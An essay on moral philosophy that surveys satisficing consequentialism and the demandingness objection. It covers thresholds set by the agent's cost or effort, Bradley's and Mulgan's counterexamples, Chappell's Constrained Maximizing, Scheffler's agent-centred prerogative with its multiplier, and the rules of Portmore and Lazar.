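# Moral thresholds that depend on the agent's cost or effort

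## Good-enough thresholds and why the agent's burden was brought in

A good-enough threshold is the minimum an act must reach to be permissible when morality does not require the best act. Most of the debate about these thresholds has been within consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. The first proposals set the threshold by how much good an act does. Later ones set it by how much welfare the agent would lose, or how much effort they would need, to do better. Philosophers made this change because the first proposals had absurd implications in some very simple cases.

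The standard form of consequentialism has no threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the classic utilitarians held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done on that occasion. Philosophers call this kind of view maximizing. If two acts tie for best, the agent may do either, but every other act is wrong. The classic utilitarians also thought that pleasure is the only good, but a maximizer can count knowledge or friendship as good too.

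Ordinary moral thinking sorts acts more finely. Required acts are wrong to omit, prohibited acts are wrong to do, and any act that is not prohibited is permissible. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued in *Saints and Heroes* that the traditional list of obligatory, indifferent and prohibited acts was incomplete. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him does something splendid, but he would have done no wrong by holding back. Such acts are supererogatory, which means that they are optional and morally better than what is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the word to a Latin term for paying out more than is due. Philosophers disagree about whether a supererogatory act must have a cost to the agent, since small favours seem to have none; the entry takes the view that it must, even if the cost is marginal.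 A maximizer cannot count the soldier's act as supererogatory, because if it was the best act open to him, it was his duty.

### The demandingness objection

Suppose someone wants to spend $100 on new shoes because her old ones are dirty but serviceable, and a charity could use the same $100 to save a life. On the maximizing view, buying the shoes is wrong because giving the money away does more good. The view also makes it wrong for her to watch television on almost any evening when she could be helping somebody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, this reasoning implies that she must keep giving as long as the recipients gain more than she loses, possibly until she is as badly off as they are, and that she must give up her life if that would save two others. Many people find this too much to ask, a complaint philosophers call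 the demandingness objection.

The objection that a duty demands too much counts only what the duty takes from the person who has it. Suppose she is permitted to keep her life, and two strangers die as a result. Their loss is larger than hers would have been, but the permission does not demand anything of them, so their deaths do not make it demanding. A critic who counted everyone's losses would return to something close to impartial consequentialism.

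Some consequentialists accept the theory's demands and conclude that our habits are at fault. Peter Singer's argument for this view starts from a child drowning in a pond, whom a passer-by can rescue by wading in and getting their clothes dirty. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must do so, partly because the sacrifice is trivial, and Singer sees no relevant difference between this child and a distant one whom a donation would save. The argument may well show that people ought to give much more than they do, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands points out, it does not show that they must do as much good as they can. To show that, Singer would have to start from a case in which the rescuer must lose both legs to save the child, or die to save two children, and there is no such agreement about those cases.

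### Slote's proposal

Michael Slote offered consequentialists a different solution in the 1984 paper *Satisficing Consequentialism*. Economists already used "satisficing" to mean taking the first satisfactory option found. They saw it as a way to save the resources that further searching would use, and so as a means to doing as well as possible overall. Slote made the bolder claim that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even though the agent could have brought about better ones.

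One of Slote's examples concerns the manager of a resort hotel. Late one evening she finds that a car has broken down outside and that the family of four inside it cannot afford to stay. She gives them a free cabin, choosing the first empty one she finds that is in good repair and big enough, without going through the whole list to find the best. Few people would say she acted wrongly because a nicer cabin was empty.

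Common sense about charity likewise seems to accept that less than the best can be enough. In *Satisficing*, Turri compares giving five percent of one's income to famine relief with giving fifty percent. The larger gift is plainly better, but the smaller one is not wrong. Satisficing consequentialism also appears to make room for supererogation, since an agent can do better than the threshold requires.

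A good-enough threshold can be either a fixed level of good that the outcome must reach, whatever else was possible, or a share of the best available, such as two-thirds of the largest improvement the agent could make.

Both answers depend only on the good produced. But in each example that made the proposal attractive, doing better would have required more of the agent. The larger gift to famine relief is a far bigger sacrifice, and finding the better cabin would have taken the manager a little more searching. Suppose instead that the best cabin is first on her list, that giving it away would cost the hotel nothing extra, and that she skips it and gives the family a worse one. It is much harder to feel that she has done enough, even though the family ends up in the same cabin as before. A threshold based only on the good produced does not distinguish between the two cases.

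### Too lax and too strict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands shows that such a threshold gives the wrong answer in two cases. If things are already good enough by the fixed standard, an agent has no duty to press a button that would make them better still, even when pressing it requires no sacrifice. On the two-thirds rule, an agent choosing between two equally easy buttons may press the one that does two-thirds as much good, although there is no reason to prefer it.

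The same rules can be harsh when burdens are heavy. An agent might be permitted not to save all six people at the cost of her own life, yet still be required to save three or four of them at that cost. The satisficer has lowered the number of people she must save, but she must still die, which was her complaint. So a "good enough" threshold can keep a demand that many people find excessive, even though it sometimes relaxes one that nobody does.

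Satisficing can permit much worse than leaving a button unpressed. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the view and argued that each lets an agent prevent a better outcome and bring about a worse one. Suppose the threshold is 20 units of good and the agent is sitting on a couch. If she stays there, the outcome will be worth 100. If she gets up and interferes, it will be worth only 20. Since 20 meets the threshold, she may interfere.

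She has gone to some trouble to destroy 80 units of good and has gained nothing. This is the gratuitous prevention of goodness, which means bringing about a worse outcome instead of a better one when nothing is gained by it. Setting the threshold as a share of the best outcome, rather than at a fixed level, only changes the figures. Under a two-thirds rule, she may not cut 100 units to 20, but she may still get up to cut them to 67.

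The couch case also raises a problem for the account of supererogation. If going beyond duty just means bringing about an outcome above the threshold, then an agent who stays seated has exceeded her duty by 80 units. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, calls this kind of result absurd. Morality may require leaning back in a chair if a great deal of good will come of it, but doing so is not heroic.

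### Mulgan's trolley

Tim Mulgan's case, from *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001), involves a killing. A trolley with ten people aboard is rolling towards a cliff. Mary is standing on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a lighter sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. If she does nothing, all ten passengers die. She knows the outcome of each option, and none would burden her. The last two columns of the table below count every life equally and compare each option with doing nothing.

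| What Mary does | Passengers saved | Bob | Net lives saved | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the heavy sandbag | 10 | lives | 10 | 100% |
| Throws the lighter sandbag | 8 | lives | 8 | 80% |
| Throws Bob in front of the trolley | 9 | dies | 8 | 80% |
| Shoots Bob, whose body stops the trolley | 10 | dies | 9 | 90% |

Mary must throw the heavy sandbag, and any theory that permits something else faces a serious objection. Turri reconstructs the argument against the satisficer in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* as follows: A satisficer will presumably say that throwing the lighter bag is good enough. If one act is good enough, so is any other act with an outcome at least as good. Shooting Bob has an outcome at least as good as throwing the lighter bag, because one more person survives. Mary may therefore shoot Bob.

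The argument works for either kind of threshold. If saving eight lives meets a fixed threshold, so does saving nine, and Slater notes in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that a rule requiring 90% of the attainable good also permits the shooting. The satisficer could raise the threshold until only using the heavy sandbag meets it, but a threshold that high in every case would make the theory about as demanding as the one it was meant to replace. Slater presents this as a dilemma in which either the threshold permits less than the best across large classes of everyday cases, and so permits abhorrent acts along with harmless ones, or it does not, and the demandingness objection stands.

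Maximizers also have trouble with killing, notably in the case of the surgeon who could secretly kill one person and use the organs to save five, but this does not defend satisficing. A maximizer can at least reply that the killing leads to the best outcome available, and that our horror reflects how badly murders usually turn out. Someone who permits the shooting of Bob cannot give that reply, since the heavy sandbag was better by the satisficer's own count. Adding a separate rule against killing would not be enough either. It would save Bob, but only by letting something other than consequences settle what is right, and it would not help with the couch case, where nobody kills anyone.

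### A reason for doing less

Turri replies to Mulgan by denying that throwing the lighter bag was ever good enough. He proposes that no outcome counts as good enough if the agent could have achieved a better one without giving up anything of appreciable importance to her. Mary can throw the heavy sandbag without any sacrifice, so only saving all ten people and leaving Bob alone is good enough, and Mulgan's argument loses the premise it starts from. The condition also answers the couch case, because staying seated requires the agent to give up nothing important. It still protects what the demandingness objection was meant to protect, since it is hard to see how a duty could demand too much of someone by requiring her to do better at no sacrifice.

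The condition is much less helpful once a sacrifice is involved. Turri imagines that Mary has a weak spine and that throwing the heavy bag would paralyse her. The condition no longer rules out her doing something else, but it does not show that she may, because it is only a necessary condition. An outcome that meets it might still not be good enough for some other reason. Turri is not sure that Mary must accept paralysis, and he concedes that satisficers need to say more about when an outcome is good enough. This gap is serious because satisficing was supposed to handle exactly those cases in which doing better would require the agent to give up something important, and the condition does not settle them.

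It did, however, change what a satisficer has to explain. Chappell draws from it the principle that a moral theory should allow worse outcomes only when there is a good reason for them. He uses that principle to build a rule he calls Constrained Maximizing, which requires the agent to do the most good she can within an acceptable burden. The natural reason for allowing a worse outcome is the burden the best act would place on the agent, which has been behind the demandingness objection from the start. Where the best act would place no burden on her, as with the couch and the sandbags, she has no excuse for doing less.

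It is unclear whether anyone can turn this idea into an acceptable rule. Bradley considered attempts to build personal sacrifice into satisficing and argued that they fail. In his view, satisficers still have to prove that some problem really calls for satisficing and that some version of it does not permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

Any such rule must also specify what counts as a burden. The word covers both cost, a loss to the agent's own welfare or interests, and effort, the willpower she must exert to perform an act. The two can differ. Chappell observes that regular exercise is hard for a lazy person but not costly.

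## Capping the sacrifice that can be required

Turri's condition requires the agent to do as well as she can without giving up anything of appreciable importance to her. This would be a complete rule if morality never required more, a possibility Turri left open but found "extremely dubious". A holiday or a good coat can be of appreciable importance to someone, and it would be strange if she were allowed to let ten people die to keep it. Turri did think that people stop believing in a moral demand once the sacrifice is large enough, but he did not say how large.

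A satisficer can try to complete the rule by replacing "appreciable" with "too great". The rule then contains a cost ceiling, the largest sacrifice that morality can require of an agent in a situation. Bradley considered a rule of this kind under the name self-sacrifice satisficing consequentialism (SSSC). In substance, SSSC permits an act if and only if every act with a better outcome would require too great a sacrifice from the agent. It always permits the best act, because no act has a better outcome. Mary may not throw the lighter sandbag, and the agent on the couch may not get up and interfere, because each could bring about a better outcome without too great a sacrifice.

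### A sacrifice that does too little good

Bradley's counterexample is a choice between three acts. The figures below are in units of utility, and the last column compares each act with A3, the best one for the agent.

| Act | Utility for the agent | Utility for others | Total | Agent's loss compared with A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| A2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

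Suppose an agent has some money that is worth 50 units to her if she keeps it (A3). Giving it to an excellent charity (A1) would produce 1,000 units of benefit for other people, and giving it to a poor charity (A2) would produce only 50. Suppose also that a loss of 50 is more than morality can require of her.

SSSC then permits her to keep the money, as its supporters would want. Unfortunately, it also permits her to give the money to the poor charity. Only A1 has a better outcome than A2, and A1 requires a sacrifice of 50, which is too great. But A2 requires the same sacrifice, so choosing A1 instead would cost her nothing more, and other people would gain another 950 units. Turri's condition also permits A2 if we read it as sufficient, because the outcome of A2 is worth 50, the same as the best outcome she can achieve while keeping her money.

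SSSC therefore still permits the gratuitous prevention of goodness, which it was designed to avoid. It mistakenly measures the sacrifice by comparing A1 with the act that is best for the agent. The excuse for choosing A2 should depend on how much more she would sacrifice by doing A1 than by doing A2.

### Constrained Maximizing

Chappell's rule, Constrained Maximizing, corrects the comparison by permitting an act if and only if it produces at least as much utility as every alternative that is either (i) acceptably burdensome or (ii) no more burdensome than the act itself. Chappell thinks the relevant burden is willpower, but the rule works equally well with cost. Clause (i) then sets the cost ceiling, and clause (ii) is the efficiency condition, which requires an agent who takes on a burden to do the most good possible without a greater burden.

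A2 fails because of clause (ii). A1 produces 950 more units than A2 and is no more burdensome, since the agent ends up with 0 either way. Joe Horton describes a case with the same structure, in which a rescuer will lose the use of his arms whether he saves one child or two.

If a loss of 50 is too much to require, A3 remains permissible. No alternative to it falls under clause (i), and none falls under clause (ii), because both cost the agent more. She may keep her money (A3) or give it to the excellent charity (A1), but she may not give it to the poor one (A2). If a loss of 50 can be required, A1 falls under clause (i) and becomes the only permissible act. The ceiling therefore affects whether she may keep her money, but not whether A2 is wrong.

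The rule also explains when an act is supererogatory. An agent goes beyond duty when she accepts a burden above the ceiling to bring about a better outcome, as when she chooses A1 and 50 is too much to require. Staying on the couch does not qualify, because it involves no burden. A2 does not qualify either, even though the agent gives up as much as she would in A1.

Chappell grants that some philosophers would call this only a weak form of supererogation, because the best act is still presumptively required and the size of the burden justifies the agent in not doing it. He thinks consequentialists should have little sympathy for anything stronger, such as the view that there is no presumption in favour of the best act.

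### How high to set the ceiling

Constrained Maximizing has no content until someone specifies which burdens are acceptable. Chappell notes that Liam Murphy discussed a similar limit on the duty of beneficence and worried that there was no principled way to set it. A worse problem is that a single limit for all situations may give bad results wherever it is set.

Slater presents a dilemma for capping required sacrifice, using an example from Ashford's *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003). Morality may sometimes require an extreme sacrifice, such as hacking off one's own leg with a fairly blunt machete. If so, the cap must be at least that high. But giving away most of a comfortable income is presumably a smaller sacrifice, so a cap that high would not exempt people from having to give that much.

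Suppose that losing the leg is a loss of 1,000 units and giving away most of one's income is a loss of 300. Under a ceiling of 1,000, a person must make either sacrifice whenever it leads to the best outcome, and under a ceiling of 200 she need not make either. No ceiling can require the leg in an emergency but exempt the income when giving it away leads to the best outcome, because the income is the smaller loss. So if the ceiling is high enough to require the leg, the person who wanted new shoes must give up about as much as she would under maximizing.

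A low cap on required sacrifice might not protect the agent if it applies to each act separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands points out that after someone gives $1,000 to save one person from starving, there will be another person in the same position, and then another. Each gift may fall under the cap while together they take nearly everything she has. A cap on the total sacrifice in a life would prevent this, but someone who had reached it would no longer have to spend even $1 to save a drowning child.

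Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that there is no absolute limit on the sacrifice that morality can require. In one of his cases, a man is stuck on railway tracks, through no fault of his own, in front of a full express train. He can save himself only by blowing up the train, which would kill most of the passengers. If the limit on required sacrifice were anything less than his life, he would be permitted to do it. Weber thinks that the man is plainly obliged not to, and that this is part of ordinary morality. Ordinary morality also forbids killing a stranger for a drug that both people need to survive.

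A defender of the ceiling could answer that these are duties not to kill, and that the ceiling was meant to limit only duties to help. Many moral theories can make that distinction, but a consequentialist who judges acts by their outcomes cannot easily do so. The machete example also does not depend on the distinction.

Some costs may be so terrible that nobody is ever required to accept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that being tortured to death might be one, even if it would save many lives. So, contrary to Weber, there could be an absolute limit on required sacrifice, though it would be too high to affect decisions about how much to give to charity.

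Weber also finds the rule too strict below the ceiling. In one example, a man has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would get some enjoyment from, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. The burden of taking her the flowers is far below the ceiling, so Constrained Maximizing makes it wrong to stay in the chair if she would gain more than he would lose. Weber thinks that moral blame would be out of place because so little good is at stake, and that most people would regard the gift as a kindness and not a duty. A consequentialist could reply that the man does something very slightly wrong. I do not find that absurd, but the rule's verdict about the train is much harder to accept.

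The obvious response is to let the ceiling on required sacrifice vary. Chappell agrees that it should, so that nobody may do only a little good when a slightly greater burden would achieve far more. Weber objects that Chappell never explains how it should vary. One way is to weigh the sacrifice against the good it would do. Samuel Scheffler proposed a version of this in which agents may count their own losses more heavily than other people's.

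### Whether a ceiling explains anything

Tim Mulgan had a more basic doubt. Slater reports that he considered defining "good enough" by the effort an outcome requires, but dismissed the idea. He did not think an act's difficulty could explain why someone is permitted not to do it, and he particularly doubted that it could be a consequentialist reason. The same objection can be made to a cap on required sacrifice. The totals in Bradley's table already include the agent's loss of 50 units, and A1 still comes out 950 units ahead, so it is not obvious why her loss should count a second time.

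Bradley did not accept that this rules out an appeal to sacrifice. Such an appeal at least offers a familiar kind of explanation, that the agent may decline to do A1 because of what she would lose. Slater rejects effort-based satisficing on other grounds, but he too thinks Mulgan's worry loses its force once we accept that an act's difficulty can affect whether it is obligatory.

Mulgan is still right that the explanation is not purely consequentialist. Impartial consequentialism treats the agent's 50 units like anyone else's, whereas the ceiling gives her special permission to keep them. A satisficer who relies on the ceiling needs some reason to treat the agent's losses differently from other people's.

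### The losses of people who go without help

Sobel bases a challenge on that need in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Many people think requiring Joe to donate would be too demanding. Yet Sally stands to lose much more than he does, and nobody thinks a morality that lets him refuse is too demanding on her.

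Sobel concludes that people who make the demandingness objection already treat the costs that morality requires someone to bear as more important than the costs it allows someone to suffer. Consequentialists deny this difference. The objection therefore cannot itself persuade us to give up consequentialism, because it has no force until we have already given up part of consequentialism.

The argument applies directly to satisficing. Sobel observes that a satisficing rule takes less from the person who could help and permits larger losses to the person who needs help. In Bradley's table, permitting A3 lets the agent keep 50 units while other people go without 1,000. We can call the rule less demanding only if we ignore those 1,000 units.

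The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that leaving them out is not a mistake, since a duty makes demands only on the person who has it. This point does not depend on the distinction between doing and allowing. If someone can save her own life only by killing an innocent person, the duty not to kill is demanding for her, even though it requires her only to allow her own death, not to cause it.

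This reply shows that the objection is coherent, but not why a loss should matter more when a duty imposes it. Sobel anticipated the reply. He says anyone may use the word "demand" for what a theory requires of agents, but they must then explain why demands in that narrow sense matter more than the other losses people bear under the theory.

In *Dimensions of Demandingness* (2016), Fiona Woollard tried to explain why Joe's costs have a role that Sally's lack. On her account, it should generally be reasonable to expect an agent to choose to do what morality requires. Joe has to choose whether to give up the kidney, and Sally has no corresponding choice to make.

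Sobel argues in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* that Woollard's idea helps only if people's reasons for action considerably favour their own interests. If we have powerful reasons to help others in desperate need, or always have strong reasons to do what morality requires, it may be perfectly reasonable to expect Joe to donate.

His other answer is about a patient who will die unless she takes someone's kidney without consent. If she obeys the prohibition, she will lose more than Joe would, but defenders of the objection do not think she may take the kidney. To forbid her to take it and still allow Joe to keep his, they must assume that causing a loss is worse than allowing one, which is the kind of assumption the objection was supposed to support.

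I think Sobel is right that the size of a cost cannot justify the ceiling by itself, but this does not show that the ceiling is a mistake. One possible reply, which Weber mentions, is that the intuition that Joe may refuse is itself evidence against counting everyone's losses equally. A satisficer can take that view if she stops presenting the ceiling as a small adjustment that leaves impartiality intact. Another reply, from Chappell, is that demands fall on a person's will and not on her welfare, but this means giving up cost as the measure of burden.

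### Requirements and reasons

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, doubts that satisficing makes morality less demanding even for the agent. Most philosophers assume that a theory is demanding if its requirements are burdensome. Case prefers to call a theory demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. His example is an onerous law that nobody enforces and everybody considers useless, though not worth the trouble of repealing. What the law requires is burdensome, but it would be odd to worry about it.

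A satisficer can lower what is required without changing what there is most reason to do. She might say that the agent in Bradley's table is permitted to choose A3 but has most reason, all things considered, to give up her 50 units and choose A1. In Case's view, such a theory is as demanding as maximizing. Satisficing is less demanding only if it is combined with a further assumption, such as that people's reasons to help others are weaker than maximizers suppose.

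Chappell accepts the combination Case has in mind. He thinks maximizing gives the right account of what we have most reason to do, and satisficing the right account of what is permissible, in a sense of "permissible" closely tied to blame. He argues more generally, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, that the central insights of the two views are compatible. Weber also takes the demandingness objection to be about moral permissibility. On this reading, the agent who keeps her money chooses worse than she could have, but nobody is entitled to resent her and she need not feel guilty.

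Case anticipated an appeal to blame. Suppose two theories agree exactly about how much reason Sam has to do something burdensome, and disagree only about whether blame would be apt if he failed to do it. Case suspects that we find the theory with blame more demanding because being blamed is unpleasant, which would give Sam a further reason to act. But then the theories would disagree about his reasons, contrary to the setup of the example.

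This seems too quick to me. The person who buys the shoes can accept that the money would have done more good elsewhere and still object to being told that she acted wrongly. Her objection need not be that guilt is unpleasant. The example of the unenforced law suggests that a requirement with no good reasons behind it is not troubling, but it does not show that strong reasons are just as troubling without a requirement as with one.

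Case's answer is that a cost ceiling can mean that people who put their own lives first have not acted wrongly, but it cannot on its own show that they chose well. Satisficing therefore does not make that choice fully reasonable, as some might have hoped.

### What satisficing still contributes

Bradley's remaining question is what satisficing adds once sacrifice is part of the rule. It is hard to see what it adds to Constrained Maximizing, since Chappell says that no set level of utility counts as good enough. Satisficing applies only to how large a burden to require, and Chappell allows that his own willpower version could instead be described as a prerogative of the kind Scheffler defended.

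Calling cost-based views "satisficing" is still defensible. Slater counts effort-based views as satisficing because the outcome must still be good enough, and effort only determines the threshold. One could say the same of cost. In Bradley's table, 50 units is good enough unless the agent can do better at an acceptable cost.

But a maximizer who added a limit on required sacrifice would reach exactly the same verdicts without the idea of "good enough". Satisficing would make a difference of its own only if the level of good already reached excused the agent from a sacrifice below that limit.

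## Weighing the sacrifice against the good it would do

A ratio can make the cost ceiling vary, so that people must give up more when more is at stake. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposed that each agent may give her own interests M times as much weight as other people's. He called this permission an agent-centred prerogative, and M is its multiplier.

### Scheffler's inequality

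Suppose an agent wants to do one act, but another would have a better outcome. Let C be what she would lose by doing the better act instead of the one she prefers, and let G be what everyone else would gain in total. The prerogative requires the better act only if

G > M × C

When M is 1, this is ordinary maximizing. As M grows the rule comes closer to egoism, though no finite M reaches it.

With M = 10 and a cost of 5, others must gain more than 50 before the agent has a duty to help them.

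| Gain to others | Net gain, counting everyone equally | Agent's loss × 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 50 | She may refuse |
| 60 | 55 | 50 | She must help |

A maximizer would require her to help in both cases, because the net gain is positive. The prerogative lets her refuse in the first case, but it does not make refusing the better choice. If her loss of 5 really counted as 50, a gain of 40 to others would not be worth it, and helping would be a mistake. But she is only permitted to give her loss this extra weight, so she may still help when others would gain 40, and doing so would be supererogatory.

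An agent with several options must compare the act she prefers with every better one. In Bradley's example, switching from the poor charity to the excellent one requires no extra sacrifice from the agent and gives others 950 more units, which is more than M × 0 whatever M is. The prerogative therefore rules out the poor charity without a separate efficiency condition. She may keep her 50 units only if M is at least 20. At M = 10, she must give them to the excellent charity, because the 1,000 units it would produce are more than 10 × 50.

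A ratio also gives better answers than a fixed ceiling in some of the cases from the last section. If taking the bouquet to his neighbour would cost Weber's man 1 unit and she would gain 3, he may stay in his chair. The dilemma about the leg and the income becomes less severe. With M = 10, someone must give up a leg, at a cost to her of 1,000 units, if others would gain more than 10,000, but she may keep income whose loss would cost her 300 if they would gain less than 3,000. If the money would do 4,000 units of good, however, she must give it up, so a comfortable person who can save lives cheaply may still have heavy duties to give.

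### Very large stakes

The inequality doesn't exempt the agent from any particular sacrifice, because for any cost C and any finite multiplier M, some good G is larger than M × C. If her life is worth as much to her as each stranger's life is to that stranger, then with M = 10 she may refuse to die for ten strangers but must die for eleven. Raising M to 1,000 only raises that number to 1,001. Scheffler asked in a footnote whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require, but he left the question open.

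The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands describes a version in which the multiplier rises with the cost. Someone might have to put up with a headache if others would gain five times as much as she loses, but give up her legs or her life only if they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997) also replaces Scheffler's prerogative with one in which values, costs and reasons are not proportional to one another. A rising multiplier makes it harder to justify requiring a large sacrifice, but as long as it stays finite, large enough stakes will still justify requiring one. Anyone who wants an absolute limit, such as one for torture, has to add it separately.

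Letting the multiplier rise is more useful against repeated demands. Suppose an agent can make twenty gifts, each of which would cost her 5 and bring others 60. At M = 10 she must make all of them. Considering the gifts together doesn't change this, since a gain of 1,200 for a cost of 100 is the same ratio. The Stanford entry suggests that the multiplier could rise with how much she gives up over her whole life, so that eventually she may stop. Unlike a lifetime cap, this need not excuse her from later rescues that would require almost no sacrifice. The multiplier could also be lower for someone who has wrongly passed up many chances to help. The entry compares this to people who retire after working mostly for themselves and feel they should give something back.

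It is still unclear what M should be. An M of 2 leaves morality very demanding, while an M of 100 makes it lenient. The Stanford entry reports a worry that no value gives acceptable verdicts in every case.

### Where the extra weight comes from

Sobel's challenge was to explain why the agent's losses should matter more than equal losses to the people she could help. Scheffler's explanation starts from the fact that each of us has a personal point of view, from which our own projects and commitments matter far more than they would to an impartial observer. He thought a moral theory could reasonably reflect this fact by giving people some freedom to act from that point of view.

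Scheffler wanted that freedom to apply throughout a person's life. A rule that required people to do the most good half the time and left them free the other half would also limit what morality demands, but he thought it would split each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist". It would also let them do anything, including torture, in their free time.

Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, accepted that people care more about their own projects but doubted that this justified permitting them to favour those projects. A maximizer can already count the pain of abandoning a project when she works out which outcome is best. Scheffler needs a further argument to get from the fact that people care more to the permission, and Kagan could not find one. The fact that people will favour themselves anyway does not make it permissible, and if it did, it would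 excuse the egoist as well.

Kagan suggested two possible justifications. A requirement that people could not bring themselves to act on might not be a genuine moral requirement, or commitments and close relationships might be valuable enough for morality to leave room for them. He was not sure either would work. Sobel's challenge therefore applies to the multiplier as much as to the ceiling. The multiplier adjusts the agent's special treatment to the stakes better than the ceiling does, but any M above 1 still needs a justification.

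### The rich uncle

Kagan also objects that the inequality depends on how much other people lose, but not on whether the agent causes the loss or only fails to prevent it. Most people think they would not have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose the money is worth 10 units to the agent and a life is worth 1,000 to the person living it. Then M must be at least 100 for her to be allowed to keep the money.

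Now suppose that she could inherit $10,000 by killing her rich uncle. Sparing him would leave her 10 units worse off, and killing him would leave him 1,000 units worse off. Since 1,000 is not more than 100 × 10, she may kill him. Lowering M enough would forbid the killing, but it would also require her to pay to save the stranger.

Weber's man on the railway tracks faces a similar choice. With M = 10, he may not blow up a full express train to save himself, as Weber wanted, but he may blow it up if only ten people are on board. A maximizer would forbid this, so a theory meant to be less demanding than maximizing is also more permissive about killing.

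Scheffler replied in *Prerogatives Without Restrictions*, an essay he revised for the 1994 edition of his book. He first argued that Kagan had confused cost with money. For most people, killing a relative would bring horror, guilt and a risk of prison, and they might well be better off without an inheritance obtained that way. Not killing the uncle is therefore a much smaller sacrifice for them than giving up $10,000 they already have, and a single value of M can allow them to keep their money but not to kill for more.

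This difference largely disappears for a killer with no conscience, if killing and letting die are equally painless for him. Scheffler admitted that his view then "seems to reward psychopathy". He answered that some of the penalties are not emotional, and that a man who feels no qualms about a murder is not necessarily better off for committing it. This may be true, but it would be strange if the uncle's protection depended on whether killing him was bad for the killer.

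Scheffler also pointed out that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they routinely kept their savings. However, under the prerogative, an agent weighs one act at a time, and no single murder would produce such a world. To use this argument, he would have to apply the weighing to general rules instead of individual acts.

His most direct answer was to replace the prerogative with what he called the no-harm version. It lets an agent give her own interests extra weight only if she does not harm anyone in pursuit of less than the best outcome. She may not kill her uncle, and the man on the tracks may not blow up the train to save himself when more people would die. Harming someone is still permissible when it leads to the best available outcome, so this is not a general rule against harm.

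Scheffler had held this view in his 1977 doctoral dissertation but gave it up because he came to think that any reason for the no-harm condition would also be a reason to forbid harm that leads to the best outcome, and he doubted that anyone had justified such a prohibition. In the later essay he no longer thought the objection was decisive. Rules against harming people are easier to teach and obey than rules that require people to prevent harm. If morality permits some acts that are less than the best, this could be a reason to exclude harmful acts from that permission without being a reason to forbid harm that does the most good.

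Scheffler thought this argument had considerable force, though he needed to show only that such a reason was possible. The no-harm version gives the right verdict about the uncle by treating harming and failing to help differently, so a consequentialist who adopts it accepts more than a special weight for the agent's own losses.

### Ranking acts twice

Portmore argues in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism* that morality can require people to do only what they have decisive reason to do, all things considered. His rule, dual-ranking act-consequentialism, ranks outcomes once by the agent's moral reasons and once by all her reasons, including self-interested ones. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative is better in both rankings.

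Suppose giving $100 to charity is morally better than buying new shoes. On Portmore's view, the agent may still buy the shoes if her own interests make buying them at least as good all things considered. Portmore does not need a multiplier, because the result depends on how her moral and self-interested reasons compare.

Portmore's rule also allows many acts in which someone gives up more than other people gain. Scheffler's theory did not deal with these acts. Portmore's rule can allow them because he does not count an agent's self-interest as a moral reason for her. If she gives up a large benefit so that a stranger can have a smaller one, keeping the benefit may be better all things considered, but not morally better.

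Lazar (2019), in *Accommodating Options*, argues that this creates a dilemma. Suppose an agent finds a windfall that nobody has a claim to. It is worth 100 units to her if she takes it and 10 to someone else if she leaves it. Common sense permits either choice. If the two people are equally well off to begin with, it also seems morally better for the windfall to go to the one who would benefit more. But if taking it is morally better, it is better in both rankings, so she is not allowed to be generous and leave it. If leaving it is morally better, she may take it, but only as a kind of permitted selfishness. Lazar finds both results implausible.

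### Lazar's cost-sensitive rule

Lazar's own rule, which he calls COST, treats an agent's interests as morally important but lets her decide whether to give them up. It permits an act if and only if the act meets at least one of these conditions:

- **(a)** No morally better alternative has a reasonable marginal cost to the agent.
- **(b)** The act is worse than each of the better alternatives with a reasonable cost only because of what it costs the agent.

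In clause (a), the marginal cost of an alternative is how much more it would cost her than the act she is considering. Whether that cost is reasonable depends on how much better the alternative is. Lazar gives no ratio. He separates which act is morally better from how much an agent must give up to do it, since morality cannot always demand a large moral improvement. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, similarly concludes that supererogation makes sense only if the grounds of rightness are comparative and have more than one dimension.

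Lazar illustrates the separation with a trolley heading towards some strangers. A father can divert it, but it will then kill his son. With five strangers, Lazar thinks that protecting his son is morally best and diverting the trolley would be wrong. With fifty or a hundred, diverting it may be morally best, but losing his son is too much to require of him. With enough strangers, the father would have to divert it. Lazar does not insist on these numbers, but uses the case to show that a parent who favours a child may be doing the best thing, doing something permissible but less good, or acting wrongly.

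COST can also avoid Kagan's objection, because it allows factors other than outcomes to make one act morally better than another. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die can hold that $10,000 is a reasonable cost to bear to avoid killing an uncle, but not to save a stranger. The drawback is that the verdict now depends on what is reasonable, and COST includes no method for deciding that. Lazar accepts that the rule is schematic and needs a fuller moral theory. He does not claim that satisfying COST is what makes an act permissible.

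Taking the windfall would be better by 90 units, and the agent would lose nothing by taking it, so leaving it fails clause (a). But leaving it is worse only because of the 100 units she would give up, so clause (b) permits her to leave it. Clause (b) counts only losses to the agent's own interests, so a parent may not use it to give away something that belongs to a child.

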